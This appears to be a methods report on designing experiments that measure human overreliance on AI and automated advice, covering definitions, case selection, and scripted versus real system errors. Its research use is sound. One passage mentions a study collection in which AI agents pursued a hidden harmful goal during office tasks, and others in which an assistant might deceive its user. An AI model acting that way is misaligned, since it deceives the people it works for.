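# Designing overreliance experiments: deliberate aid errors and the timing of advice

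## What an overreliance experiment has to make visible

An overreliance experiment tests whether people follow an automated aid when they should not. The aid can be any automated system that advises a person on a decision, such as a cockpit tool that diagnoses engine faults, software that marks suspicious patches on X-rays, or a chatbot that answers tax questions. Such aids are usually right but sometimes wrong, and often no label tells the user which advice is wrong. People can err by taking bad advice, which researchers call overreliance, or by rejecting good advice, which they call underreliance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies of automated aids, found that both novices and experts tend to defer to the aids, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent this.

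### One trial

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review, participants chose "genuine" or "fake" and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw a text classifier's prediction and could keep or change their answer. Each correct answer earned 12 cents. Each participant judged sixteen reviews, and the advice was wrong on eight of them.

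The researchers could score all this because they knew which reviews were fake. The reviews came from a public data set in which crowd workers had written the fake ones. Without a known answer, an experiment can still measure how far advice moves people. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended, talked with an assistant that called the experts' risk estimates exaggerated, and decided again. The study counted a switch to rejection as following the assistant. This measure needs no correct answer, so it cannot show that anyone's switch was a mistake.

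This requirement has kept the field close to questions with right and wrong answers, a restriction that *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out. A person who lets a chatbot draft a cover letter may be relying on it too heavily, but nobody can mark the letter "incorrect", so the study instead measures how closely the finished text resembles the AI's suggestions.

### Why agreement is not reliance

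The most obvious measure of overreliance, how often people's final answers match the advice, is a poor one. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, and found agreement between clinician and aid as high as 81%. That figure includes cases where the clinician had already settled on the right diagnosis before the aid displayed it. Agreement measures ignore the first decision, so they cannot show whether the advice influenced the final one.

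Counting only cases of wrong advice does not solve this, because people also make mistakes without help. In the hotel-review study, the group that saw advice without an explanation got 55.5% of first answers right. When a first answer was right and the advice was wrong, participants gave up the right answer about 28% of the time. If first answers were equally accurate whether the coming advice was right or wrong, and nobody dropped an answer the aid had confirmed, then on reviews with wrong advice 44.5% of answers were wrong from the start and about 16% (28% of 55.5%) became wrong after the advice. About 60% of final answers therefore matched the wrong advice, but roughly three in four of those were wrong before the advice appeared. If a study asked for only a single answer and reported "60% overreliance", most of the errors it attributed to the aid would be ones people would have made without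 it.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes overreliance as typically defined by whether people accept a system's incorrect output. That definition doesn't account for what they would have done without the system. The rest of this report uses a narrower definition, in which overreliance means following wrong advice in a case the person would otherwise have got right.

An experiment can detect overreliance only if the aid sometimes errs. Suppose two people each judge twenty cases with an aid that is always right. One checks every case carefully, the other copies the advice without reading the cases, and both score twenty. If the aid errs on four of the cases, the copier's score drops to sixteen, while the checker may catch three of the errors and score nineteen.

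A similar confusion can affect comparisons between designs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw the two assessments behind the overall advice, one based on photographs and the other on specifications. Seeing the two agree made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, although agreement was unrelated to correctness. If the aid had always been right, the display would have looked like an improvement.

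### The eight outcomes of a trial

If the experimenter knows the person's first judgment, the advice and the final answer, each of which can be right or wrong, a trial has eight possible outcomes. The table compares the narrow reading, which follows Schemmer and colleagues, with the looser "traditional" one, as laid out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026).

| First judgment | Advice | Final answer | Narrow reading | Looser reading |
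|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | **overreliance** | overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | rightly kept own answer | appropriate |
| wrong | right | wrong | **underreliance** | underreliance |
| wrong | right | right | rightly followed advice | appropriate |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | shows nothing | overreliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | shows nothing | appropriate |
| right | right | right | shows nothing | appropriate |
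| right | right | wrong | shows nothing | underreliance |

In the bottom four rows the person and the aid agreed from the start, at least when there are only two possible answers. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving these rows out. If all three answers are the same, we can't tell whether the person relied on the aid or on their own judgment. And if the person abandons an answer that the aid has just confirmed, something other than reliance caused the change. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, exclude the same cases on decision-theoretic grounds. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the aid's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own, which is undefined when the two are the same.

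With three or more options, the bottom rows are harder to interpret because the participant and the aid can both be wrong and still disagree. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people sorted fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue. Suppose the patient has a cold, the participant first picks influenza and the aid recommends dengue. A participant who then switches to dengue has clearly followed the aid, but this is not overreliance in the narrow sense, since the participant would have been wrong anyway.

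The top four rows give two rates. The overreliance rate is the share of trials ending in a wrong answer among those where the first judgment was right and the advice wrong. The underreliance rate is the same share among trials where the first judgment was wrong and the advice right. In the hotel-review study, these were about 28% and 70% for participants who saw no explanations. Participants mostly kept their first judgment, whether it was right or wrong. They were barely better than chance at the task, so many of their correct first judgments must have been lucky guesses, and abandoning a lucky guess is a less serious failure than abandoning something one knows.

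The denominators of published rates need checking. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, reports that people were misled 1.7% of the times they were initially correct and missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped. If the 1.7% is a share of all initially correct answers, including those where the advice was also right, it is not comparable with 28%. If the advice were wrong on one in ten of those answers, 1.7% overall would mean that people were misled 17% of the times they could have been.

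Studies also define overreliance differently, so two papers can both report it while counting opposite outcomes. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the looser definition, ten used the narrow one, and two used a third scheme, under which a person who rightly switches to correct advice shows "beneficial over-reliance". Campagner and colleagues also use that label.

A deeper objection is that the table judges reliance in hindsight. Schemmer and colleagues give an example from automation research in which the automation is right 99% of the time and the unaided person 50%. Someone who always follows the automation gets 990 of 1,000 cases right instead of about 500, so the strategy is hard to fault. Yet about five of the ten automation errors will fall on cases the person would have got right, and the table counts those as overreliance. Guo and colleagues object that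 scoring case by case mixes up a false belief about how often the aid is right with an inability to tell good advice from bad in a particular case. They also point out that teams of people and AI often do better than people alone and worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should have followed the AI more, while the case-by-case count contradicts this by attributing most of the loss to people accepting the AI's errors. They propose comparing how often a person follows the aid with how often an ideally rational decision-maker would, given the same information.

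Both measures are useful. The table counts the individual decisions that the advice made worse, and for a hospital aid that count matters even if following the advice was a sensible policy. But the count cannot show that the person should have known better. That requires the case itself to contain something that reveals the error, so Schemmer and colleagues limit their concept to aids whose errors have a pattern a person could detect.

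### Wrong advice and missing advice

So far the aid has always offered an answer, but many aids are alarms and monitors that signal only when they detect a problem, and these can also fail by giving no signal. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, a warning system reports a fire in the left engine, and the crew shuts the engine down although it is healthy and the other instruments look normal. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, the aircraft drifts off its altitude, no alert sounds, and nobody checks the altimeter. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, imperfect aids lead people into both kinds of error.

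The word "because" in the second definition needs the same care as agreement did, since people also overlook things without any aid. If 20 of 100 people miss a fault when they monitor unaided, and 45 of 100 miss it when a normally dependable alarm stays silent, the alarm accounts for about 25 misses. It could have harmed only the 80 people who would have caught the fault unaided, so the omission rate is about 31%, not 45%. (The figures are invented, and assume that the alarm's silence helped nobody.) Omission errors are also hard to observe in the hotel-review format, because asking people "is there a fault here?" before they see whether the aid flags one draws their attention to what they might have missed.

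### Where the method came from

Overreliance experiments draw on two lines of research. The first comes from aviation and process control, where engineers and psychologists worried that operators supervising automatic systems would stop monitoring them. The early cockpit-simulator studies exposed pilots to aids that failed. Researchers in this field also used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. By the early 1990s, they treated trust in the machine and confidence in oneself as the attitudes that determine whether people hand over control.

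The before-and-after format came from psychologists who studied how people take advice from other people. In their judge-advisor set-up, a "judge" makes a decision, hears from an "advisor", and decides again. The psychologists mostly looked at how much of the advice people accepted, and less at whether they should have accepted it.

AI researchers put the two together. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates the surge of such studies to around 2020. They typically used models that predict a single label, such as "fake" or "genuine". A person can accept or reject a label as a whole, so these studies fit the eight-row table. A chatbot's answer may be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, so researchers studying chatbots have to decide which claim counts as the advice before they can fill in a row. Schemmer and colleagues set out the narrow reading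 in 2023, and most of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review appeared between then and 2025.

### The decisions behind a trial

Each number from the hotel-review study depends on choices that its designers could have made differently. They had to choose which reviews to show, and they would have learned little about overreliance from a review that no human reader could classify. They used errors that a working classifier had made instead of inventing some. For comparison they used each participant's own first answer, where other studies use a separate group that never sees the aid. Their classifier was right on 86% of reviews, but they sampled the cases so that its advice was wrong on half. Participants who sensed this had reason to distrust the aid, which may partly explain the 70% underreliance.

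The placement of errors also matters, since a participant who catches one on the second review may treat the remaining fourteen differently from a participant who first catches one on the fifteenth. So does the timing of the advice, which in this study came only after a first answer. The participants were online recruits paid per correct answer, and the authors note that professionals who screen reviews might behave differently. The task was only modestly realistic, with sixteen short judgments and little at stake. Participants were told roughly how the aid worked but not how accurate it was. The analysis has to settle how many error trials each person needs, whom to exclude, and what to divide by. Each person saw eight reviews with wrong advice, but at 55.5% first-answer accuracy, only four or five of those would have had a correct first answer and so could have shown overreliance.

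## Selecting cases where following the advice is a mistake

An experiment with better case selection wastes fewer wrong-advice trials than the hotel-review study did. A case can show overreliance only if the researcher can defend one answer as correct, people working without the aid reach that answer at a rate well above chance, and participants have some way to detect the error in the advice.

### What a usable case needs

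Some answer keys record how events turned out, which nobody could have known from the case alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical loan applications with identical entries, on which an aid gives identical advice. One borrower defaults and the other repays, so an answer key based on outcomes marks the same advice right for one application and wrong for the other. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend has the same problem, so some of the "wrong" advice in such studies was probably sound. Cases are safer when the answer follows from the material itself, as with an invoice that doesn't add up.

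Baseline accuracy needs to be above chance because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a share k of people facing two options know the answer and the rest guess at random, the share who answer correctly is p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1. In the hotel-review study, where p was 55.5%, k is 11%, and only about one in five correct first answers reflected knowledge. At p = 80%, k is 60%, and three in four correct first answers reflect knowledge. Real people also have hunches, but the model shows how little knowledge there is for wrong advice to override when the baseline is 55%.

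Fok and Weld mainly argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person check the answer. If an aid draws a path through a maze, anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If an aid labels a film review positive and highlights the phrases that led to the label, a person still can't tell from the highlights whether the review as a whole is positive. Fok and Weld list 29 task comparisons from published studies. In the five where the explanation allowed a check, people with the aid outperformed both the aid alone and people alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did as well when they got the advice and a confidence score without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified studies whose results they already knew, so the pattern still needs a direct test.

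For each wrong-advice case, a researcher can write one sentence naming what a careful participant would look at and what they would find there. If nobody can write that sentence, the case should be dropped. The direction of the error also affects how hard it is to catch. When an aid draws a path through a blocked maze, the error is easy to catch, but when it wrongly reports that there is no path, the participant has to search the maze. Checking also takes knowledge, so a shadow that reveals the error to a radiologist may not help someone recruited online.

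### Piloting without the aid

Whether someone can solve a case without the aid depends on the person, so the pilot should use people from the same population as the main study. They answer perhaps three times as many cases as the study needs, all without the aid. The researcher then keeps the cases whose accuracy falls within a chosen range. For a two-option task, 65% to 85% correct would be reasonable. Too many correct answers are guesses when accuracy is below this range. If accuracy is above it, the aid's errors are so obvious that almost nobody follows them, and participants may start to distrust the aid on every other case.

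The pilot has to be large enough to estimate how often people get each case right without aid. If 30 people answer a case that 70% of the population would get right, the estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so cases from well outside the band will slip in. With 100 people, the standard error falls to about 5 points. Sixty cases with 30 answers each require 1,800 answers, or 90 people answering 20 cases each. Some cases will still pass because their pilot group happened to do well, and these will look harder when tested again. The main analysis should therefore measure its own unaided baseline instead of reusing the pilot figure.

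The researcher then matches cases with similar pilot accuracy in pairs, and gives wrong advice on one case in each pair and right advice on the other. If the researcher controls the advice, it's better still to swap the advice within each pair for half of the participants, so that every case appears with both kinds of advice and serves as its own match. Swapping is impossible if the wrong advice comes from a working system's own errors, so the researcher has to look for a correctly advised case of equal difficulty. Raees and Papangelis note that studies often leave out task difficulty when they measure reliance.

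### When wrong advice falls on the hardest cases

Suppose that, without the aid, 90% of people get an easy case right and 60% get a hard one right. Under the know-or-guess model, 80 of 100 people know the answer to the easy case and 10 guess it correctly. For the hard case, 20 know the answer and 40 guess it correctly. The aid then gives wrong advice. Assume that one in ten of those who know the answer switch to the aid's answer, that six in ten of the lucky guessers do, and that nobody changes a wrong answer that matches the advice.

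| Per 100 people given wrong advice | Easy case | Hard case | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the advice | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Gave up the right answer | 14 | 26 | 20 |
| **Overreliance rate** | **16%** | **43%** | **27%** |
| Final answers matching the wrong advice | 24% | 66% | 45% |

If the aid errs only on hard cases, the measured overreliance rate is 43%. The same people, behaving the same way, would have a rate of 27% if the errors were split equally between easy and hard cases. Excluding people whose initial answer was wrong does not remove the inflation, because lucky guessers make up two thirds of those who remain on a hard case and one ninth on an easy one. A second interface tested with errors only on easy cases would have a rate of 16%, so it would seem to cut overreliance by more than half even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

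For an aid that fails on hard cases, 43% is a fair estimate of how often it misleads people whose initial answer is right. Matching also removes a cue that real users might use, which is that the aid is least reliable where they feel unsure. Researchers who want to compare interfaces or groups of people should therefore match. Those who want to know how a particular aid affects its users should keep its natural pattern of errors and report the difficulty alongside the result.

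### Picking cases by the model's low confidence

One shortcut to finding errors is to take the cases on which the model is least confident. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using 1,886 questions from nine collections that ranged from graduate-level science to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The model answered each question twenty times and rated its confidence. About 420 people recruited online answered the same questions without seeing the model's answers. The researchers then picked the 10% of questions in each collection (20% in one) on which the model was least confident. They set some of these aside for calibration, which left 122 for testing.

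The model was right on 46 of the 122 questions and wrong on 76. Its error rate was 62%, twice the 31% on the full test set, so the shortcut does find errors, but mostly on questions that people also find harder. Without assistance, people got 43.5% of answers right on the questions the model got right and only 19.3% on those it got wrong.

Another 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy was 17.4 points higher than the unassisted group's where the model was right and 5.3 points higher where it was wrong, though the 5.3-point difference could be chance. Under the narrow definition, this asymmetry does not establish overreliance, although Xu and colleagues take it as a sign of it. People who ignored every wrong suggestion would have scored the same 19.3% as the unassisted group, so they would have shown no gain either. Xu and colleagues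 also report that participants adopted a suggestion on 61% of the answers where the model was wrong, against 77% where it was right. Participants therefore discriminated poorly between right and wrong suggestions, but where the model was wrong, most of them would have answered incorrectly without it.

The accuracy figures that Xu and colleagues give for an ideal division of labour imply that, of the 76 questions the model got wrong, the majority of unassisted people got 19 right. Wrong advice could do the most damage on questions like these, which make up about 16% of the low-confidence set and 8.9% of the full test set. To collect 40 of them, a researcher would have to screen about 450 questions chosen at random, or about 260 chosen for low confidence.

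Even these counts are rough, since each majority comes from only three answers. If half of all people would get a question right, two separate groups of three would produce a right majority followed by a wrong one a quarter of the time, even if the advice had no effect. So some of the 15 items that the authors label as over-reliance, because the unassisted majority was right and the assisted majority wrong, may be due to chance. Participants in the unassisted group were also allowed to search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they did not depend on AI alone, so their accuracy may be higher than people would achieve without help.

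Selecting cases by low confidence also leaves out the model's confident errors. These matter most when the aid shows users its confidence, because nothing on the screen warns them. On the three collections about deception, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so selecting by low confidence does not help find errors there.

### The mix of answers

Two sets of cases can be equally difficult but differ in how often each answer is correct, which changes whether following the advice is sensible. In a standard breast-cancer screening example used by von Felten and colleagues, the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. Of 1,000 women, the test flags 8 of the 10 with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it, so only about 7% of flags are correct. In a laboratory study with 500 sick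 and 500 healthy women, the same test would produce 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 89% would be correct. A radiologist who is as sceptical of flags in the laboratory as in the clinic will reject correct ones and score as underreliant, while a participant who ignores how rare cancer is will do well.

Psychologists call ignoring such background frequencies base-rate neglect. To study how it interacts with a skewed aid, von Felten and colleagues trained one model on equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue, and another on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. They drew 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so the two aids were equally accurate on the cases shown but differed in what they recommended. Overreliance, measured as how often participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice, was 42% with the balanced model and 25% with the skewed one. Underreliance,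 measured as how often they failed to take up correct advice, was 45% with the balanced model and 88% with the skewed one.

The authors suggest that participants noticed the tilt towards dengue and began to disregard the advice. Participants also named dengue more and more often over the trials with the skewed model, even in their first answers, although the instructions had described it as very rare in Europe. The authors interpret this as biased advice amplifying base-rate neglect, and allow that anchoring on the advice may explain part of it. Participants may also have concluded from the advice that dengue was common in this group of patients, which would be reasonable.

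The instructions also conflicted with the answer key. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous symptoms and included the three diseases in equal proportions, so a participant who properly weighed the stated rarity of dengue would lose points. Researchers can avoid this by telling participants the actual proportions in the set, or by using cases whose details determine the answer regardless of how common each disease is. Correct and incorrect advice should each recommend every answer equally often, so that participants can't spot errors by noticing that the aid keeps repeating one diagnosis.

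### Grading the outcome or the strategy

As the screening example shows, whether following advice is a mistake depends on the standard used. Fok and Weld call the usual standard outcome-graded, meaning that following wrong advice counts as overreliance. They too object that this judges people in hindsight. Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, a person should follow the aid when, and only when, it can be expected to do better than they would.

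Whether people should expect to do better by following the advice depends on what they know. Someone who knows only that the aid has a better record than they do should always follow it, and so will never outperform it. Someone who can also recognise when the aid fails can do better than it, as in Fok and Weld's example of a photographer who overrides the camera's automatic exposure in snow.

Guo and colleagues turn the strategic standard into a measurement. In an invented example, a person and an aid disagree on 100 two-option cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. On the 50 cases with a sharp photograph, the person is right 35 times and the aid 15. On the 50 with a blurred photograph, the aid is right 45 times and the person 5. Always following the aid scores 15 + 45 = 60, which is the baseline. Following it only on blurred photographs scores 35 + 45 = 80, which is the benchmark.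 The 20-point difference is the most that good judgment about when to follow the aid could add.

Suppose the person follows the aid on 30 sharp and 40 blurred cases. They get 23 sharp cases right (9 with the aid, 14 alone) and 37 blurred ones (36 with the aid, 1 alone). Their total of 60 is no better than always following the aid. The person followed the aid 70% of the time, where an ideal decision-maker would have done so 50% of the time, and Guo and colleagues would call that over-reliance. They then calculate the best possible score for someone who still follows the aid 70 times, which is 72, from following it on all 50 blurred cases and 20 sharp ones. The loss from following too often is (80 − 72)/20, or 40% of the possible gain. The loss from following on the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, is (72 − 60)/20, or 60%.

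Outcome grading gives the same person an overreliance rate of 63%, because they followed the aid on 25 of the 40 cases where it was wrong. Under strategy grading, four of those 25 are not mistakes, because the photographs were blurred and following the aid was the right policy. Strategy grading also counts as mistakes the 9 cases with sharp photographs where the person followed the aid and happened to be right.

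Raees and Papangelis take the opposite view of blanket deference, arguing that a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system may perform well but is merely complying, not relying on it appropriately. In practice, whether the strategic standard counts an error against someone depends on how the researcher describes the cases, so the dispute is largely about what a person should have noticed. If the description leaves out the quality of the photographs, the ideal decision-maker follows the aid all 100 times and none of the 25 errors counts against the person. If it is detailed enough to identify every case, and each case has one fixed answer, the ideal decision-maker is always right and strategy grading gives the same results as outcome grading.

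Case selection can narrow the gap between the two standards. If every wrong-advice case contains a visible sign of the error, following the advice will usually be a mistake by both standards, unless checking takes more time or effort than it is worth at the aid's error rate. However, the results will then apply only to errors that people could have detected. Researchers who also want undetectable errors for realism can label those cases in advance and report them separately.

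### Cases on which experts disagree

Some tasks may have no single correct answer. Fok and Weld draw on research into group decisions that separates problems with a demonstrable solution, such as a sum, from matters of judgment or taste. The 15 items that Xu and colleagues label as over-reliance include questions about humour, such as captions for a magazine cartoon, and about which films resemble each other. It is hard to say that a participant who changes their mind about a joke has made a mistake.

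Answer keys can also depend on a contestable definition. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception collections, AI agents carried out office tasks while pursuing a hidden harmful goal, and participants judged whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. The researchers labelled a transcript deceptive only if the agent achieved the hidden goal, so a participant who judged a failed attempt suspicious would be marked wrong.

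When a question has a true answer that only experts can estimate, as with many medical images, researchers often use the majority view of a panel. Its reliability depends on how the panel splits. Suppose each of five experts is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they err independently, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. The majority is then right about 99% of the time when the panel is unanimous, about 93% when it splits four to one, and only 70% when it splits three to two. In the last group, three in ten pieces of "wrong" advice are right, and the study counts the people they helped as misled. Experts who trained together tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figures are probably lower.

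The simplest remedy is to keep only cases on which the panel agrees, but this removes the hard cases for which people most want an aid. A veterinary radiology study instead oversampled disputed images. A compromise is to keep the disputed cases and weight them. If the panel's split makes the advice 70% likely to be wrong, a participant who switches to it from the opposite answer counts as 0.7 of an overreliance error and 0.3 of a correct switch. Where the experts disagree about values instead of facts, weighting will not help, and the study can only measure how far the advice moved people's answers, as the budget study did.

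## Scripting aid errors or using a real system's errors

After choosing the cases, the researcher needs wrong advice to go with them. Scripted errors are ones the experimenter decides on, for example by writing the advice by hand or reversing labels. Natural errors are mistakes that a working system made by itself, which the researcher either collects beforehand or waits for while participants use the system live.

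Published accounts often leave unclear whether a study scripted the aid's errors or used a real system's. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, tabulate 18 studies, with a column for how the AI's error came about. One entry describes the errors as naturalistic, and another records that researchers injected misinformation into a model's responses. Most of the others give only the kind of wrong content participants saw. The entry for a maze experiment, "Incorrect predictions accompanied by explanations", omits that the researchers simulated the aid and its mistakes. In the experiments below, the share of people who chose the aid's wrong answer ranges from none to 82%, partly because of how the researchers built the errors.

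### Four ways to obtain wrong advice

Writing the advice by hand gives researchers the most control. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (2021), 80 undergraduates played patients with stomach complaints. A simulated system called MediBot diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, which was the most likely condition but the wrong one, and some weeks later changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease. Researchers could not rely on a working system to make and then correct that mistake at the chosen times. But scripted errors are limited to what their writer can imagine. Someone who knows the right answer may write an error that nobody would believe, or one more misleading than any a model would make, so the results partly reflect the writer's skill. Having several people write errors for each case at least shows how much the results depend on the writer.

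If the advice is a single label, the researcher can replace the correct label with a wrong one. Any case can then come with right or wrong advice, so the researcher can swap the advice within matched pairs. Single labels also work when the aid does not exist. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students diagnosed ear conditions from photographs of eardrums, with suggestions from an invented AI. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, though they did not mislead the most experienced physicians.

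Flipping works badly when the aid shows more than a label. If a classifier labels a review fake and highlights the phrases behind that label, those phrases will still point to "fake" after the researcher flips the label to "genuine". Random flipping also puts errors where the real system would not make them. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of easy cases and 35% of hard ones, and there are equally many of each. Seven in eight of its natural errors then fall on hard cases, while random flips fall equally on both. With the know-or-guess figures used earlier for easy and hard cases, the overreliance rate would be 38% on the natural errors and 27% on the flipped ones.

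Using a working model's own mistakes preserves their distribution and wording. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students chose medications for patients described in exam questions. Each saw 15 questions drawn at random from a bank of 817, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. Each student therefore received about four wrong recommendations on average, and the study collected responses to about 1,000. Researchers can also fix the proportion of errors. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports a 2021 trial with 22 physicians in which the AI's list of ten diagnoses included the right one for eight of the sixteen patients.

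Natural errors bring back the problem of wrong advice falling on the hardest cases. If the test cases have been published, the model may also have seen the answers in training and so err less often than it would on new patients. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which showed GPT-4's diagnoses to 101 radiologists, checked for this by having the model continue the case descriptions, and found that its continuations bore little resemblance to the originals. A bank of collected errors also becomes outdated, as later models may no longer make the mistakes that GPT-4o made.

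Live use comes closest to practice because participants decide what to ask. Blanchard and colleagues list a study in which members of the public used language models as medical assistants on ten clinical scenarios, and a field experiment that gave Boston Consulting Group consultants tasks within and beyond the AI's abilities. In the medical study, people with a model identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. Some of the failures therefore arose in the exchange between person and model, which a study with prepared advice would miss.

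A real system's errors are more realistic, but the researcher can't control who receives them. Suppose participants who ask carefully get a wrong answer on 10% of tasks and those who ask carelessly get one on 30%. If the two groups are equally large, three quarters of the error trials come from the careless askers, who may also be the least likely to check. Comparing trials with wrong and right advice then partly compares different people. The provider may also update the model during the study, so researchers need to record its version and save every conversation.

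### Plausible errors and conspicuous errors

An error is plausible if someone who has not checked it would believe it, and conspicuous if someone who does check would notice it. A wrong total on an invoice can be both, because it looks right until someone adds up the lines. A researcher can measure plausibility by asking a pilot group to rate the advice without working through the case. To measure conspicuousness, the researcher can tell another group that some of the advice is wrong and count how many people find the errors.

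Plausible errors in an aid can make people less accurate than they would be without it. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Each student answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, according to a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026). The researchers deliberately constructed the misleading explanations, which often had accurate premises but a flawed conclusion. Students got 21% of answers right without an explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one.

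Solan also gives the share of wrong answers that fell on the particular option the misleading explanation promoted. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows where all the answers went:

| Group | Right answer | Promoted wrong option | Other wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| Correct explanation | 23% | 23% | 54% |
| Misleading explanation | 9% | 64% | 27% |

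Misleading explanations raised the share of answers going to the promoted option by 44 percentage points. The share of correct answers fell by only 12 points, and the other 32 points came from different wrong answers. If the questions had five options, as such exam questions commonly do, guessing alone would yield 20% correct, so these students had almost no knowledge for the explanations to override. The trial is good evidence that a persuasive text can steer people who don't know the answer, but much weaker evidence about overreliance in the narrow sense.

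The students' responses varied widely between questions. On the highly persuasive items, 82% chose the promoted answer, against 18% of the control group. On the less persuasive items, 42% did, against 23% of the control group. Unless the researchers rated persuasiveness beforehand, "highly persuasive" is only another name for that result. Still, a researcher who had written only the less persuasive errors would have reported an effect less than a third as large as one who had written only the highly persuasive ones.

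The clearest experiment on conspicuous errors is an older one with a simulated aid. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The aid suggested the right exit 80% of the time. When it was wrong, any path it displayed ran through a wall. The paper uses the looser definition of overreliance, under which someone guessing at random would score 25%.

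In one of their comparisons, they varied how easily people could spot the mistake in large mazes. Some people saw only the suggested exit, some a written list of turns and some a highlighted path. For two further groups, the highlighted path either stopped where it would have illegally crossed a wall or turned blue after crossing it. Nobody in the blue-path group followed a wrong suggestion, but that group had only 15 people. If 18% of people would follow such an error at least once, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that nobody in a group of 15 did. The researchers also recruited the two further groups later and compared them with participants from their earlier studies, so people were not randomly assigned across all the groups.

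The blue path is also a feature that only a scripted error is likely to have, because a developer whose program could detect that a path crossed a wall would make it discard the path. The experiment therefore gives a useful lower limit on overreliance when the display exposes the error. Overreliance will usually be higher with an aid whose mistakes its developers cannot detect.

### Errors that come with reasons

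Experimenters should report separately whether an explanation accompanies the error, because explanations can expose a mistake or make it more convincing. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a highlighted path lowered overreliance in large mazes compared with a suggestion alone, since tracing a path is quicker than solving the maze. They found no clear difference in small and medium mazes.

Medical explanations are harder to check. Khanna and colleagues found that adding GPT-4o's reasoning to its recommendation raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. They argue that the model writes equally fluent reasons in both cases, while readers take fluency as a sign of accuracy. The drop was 6.6 points when the advice gave two options with probabilities and 3.1 points when it gave a single recommendation.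 Students were randomly assigned to see the reasoning, so the difficulty of the questions the model got wrong cannot explain these effects.

A study described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, found that AI explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale, so the same error can be plausible to one group and obvious to another.

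Teng and colleagues found no significant benefit from correct explanations, which may be partly due to how the texts were written. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary, describes the correct explanations as rigorously verified, so errors in them are unlikely to be the cause. But if they had supported the right option as forcefully as the misleading ones supported the wrong one, accuracy should have risen far above 23%. Explanations of similar length and format are not necessarily equally persuasive. In Khanna's study, the same model wrote the right and wrong explanations under the same instructions, and the benefit and harm were close in size. Researchers who script explanations can get closer to this balance by having the same author or model argue for a right and a wrong answer to every question, then checking in a pilot that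 readers find both equally convincing.

### Direction and pattern

False alarms and misses need separate counts. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* separated them by pairing both correct and incorrect AI feedback with radiographs that did and did not show disease. A combined overreliance rate depends on the mix of errors. If people follow 30% of false alarms and 10% of misses, the combined rate is 25% with six false alarms and two misses, but 15% with two false alarms and six misses.

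Errors can also cluster in one type of case. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread theirs evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. Like matching on difficulty, this removes a cue that real users might learn. Blanchard and colleagues report that describing where an AI tends to fail helped people catch errors in three domains, but evenly spread errors would have no such pattern to describe.

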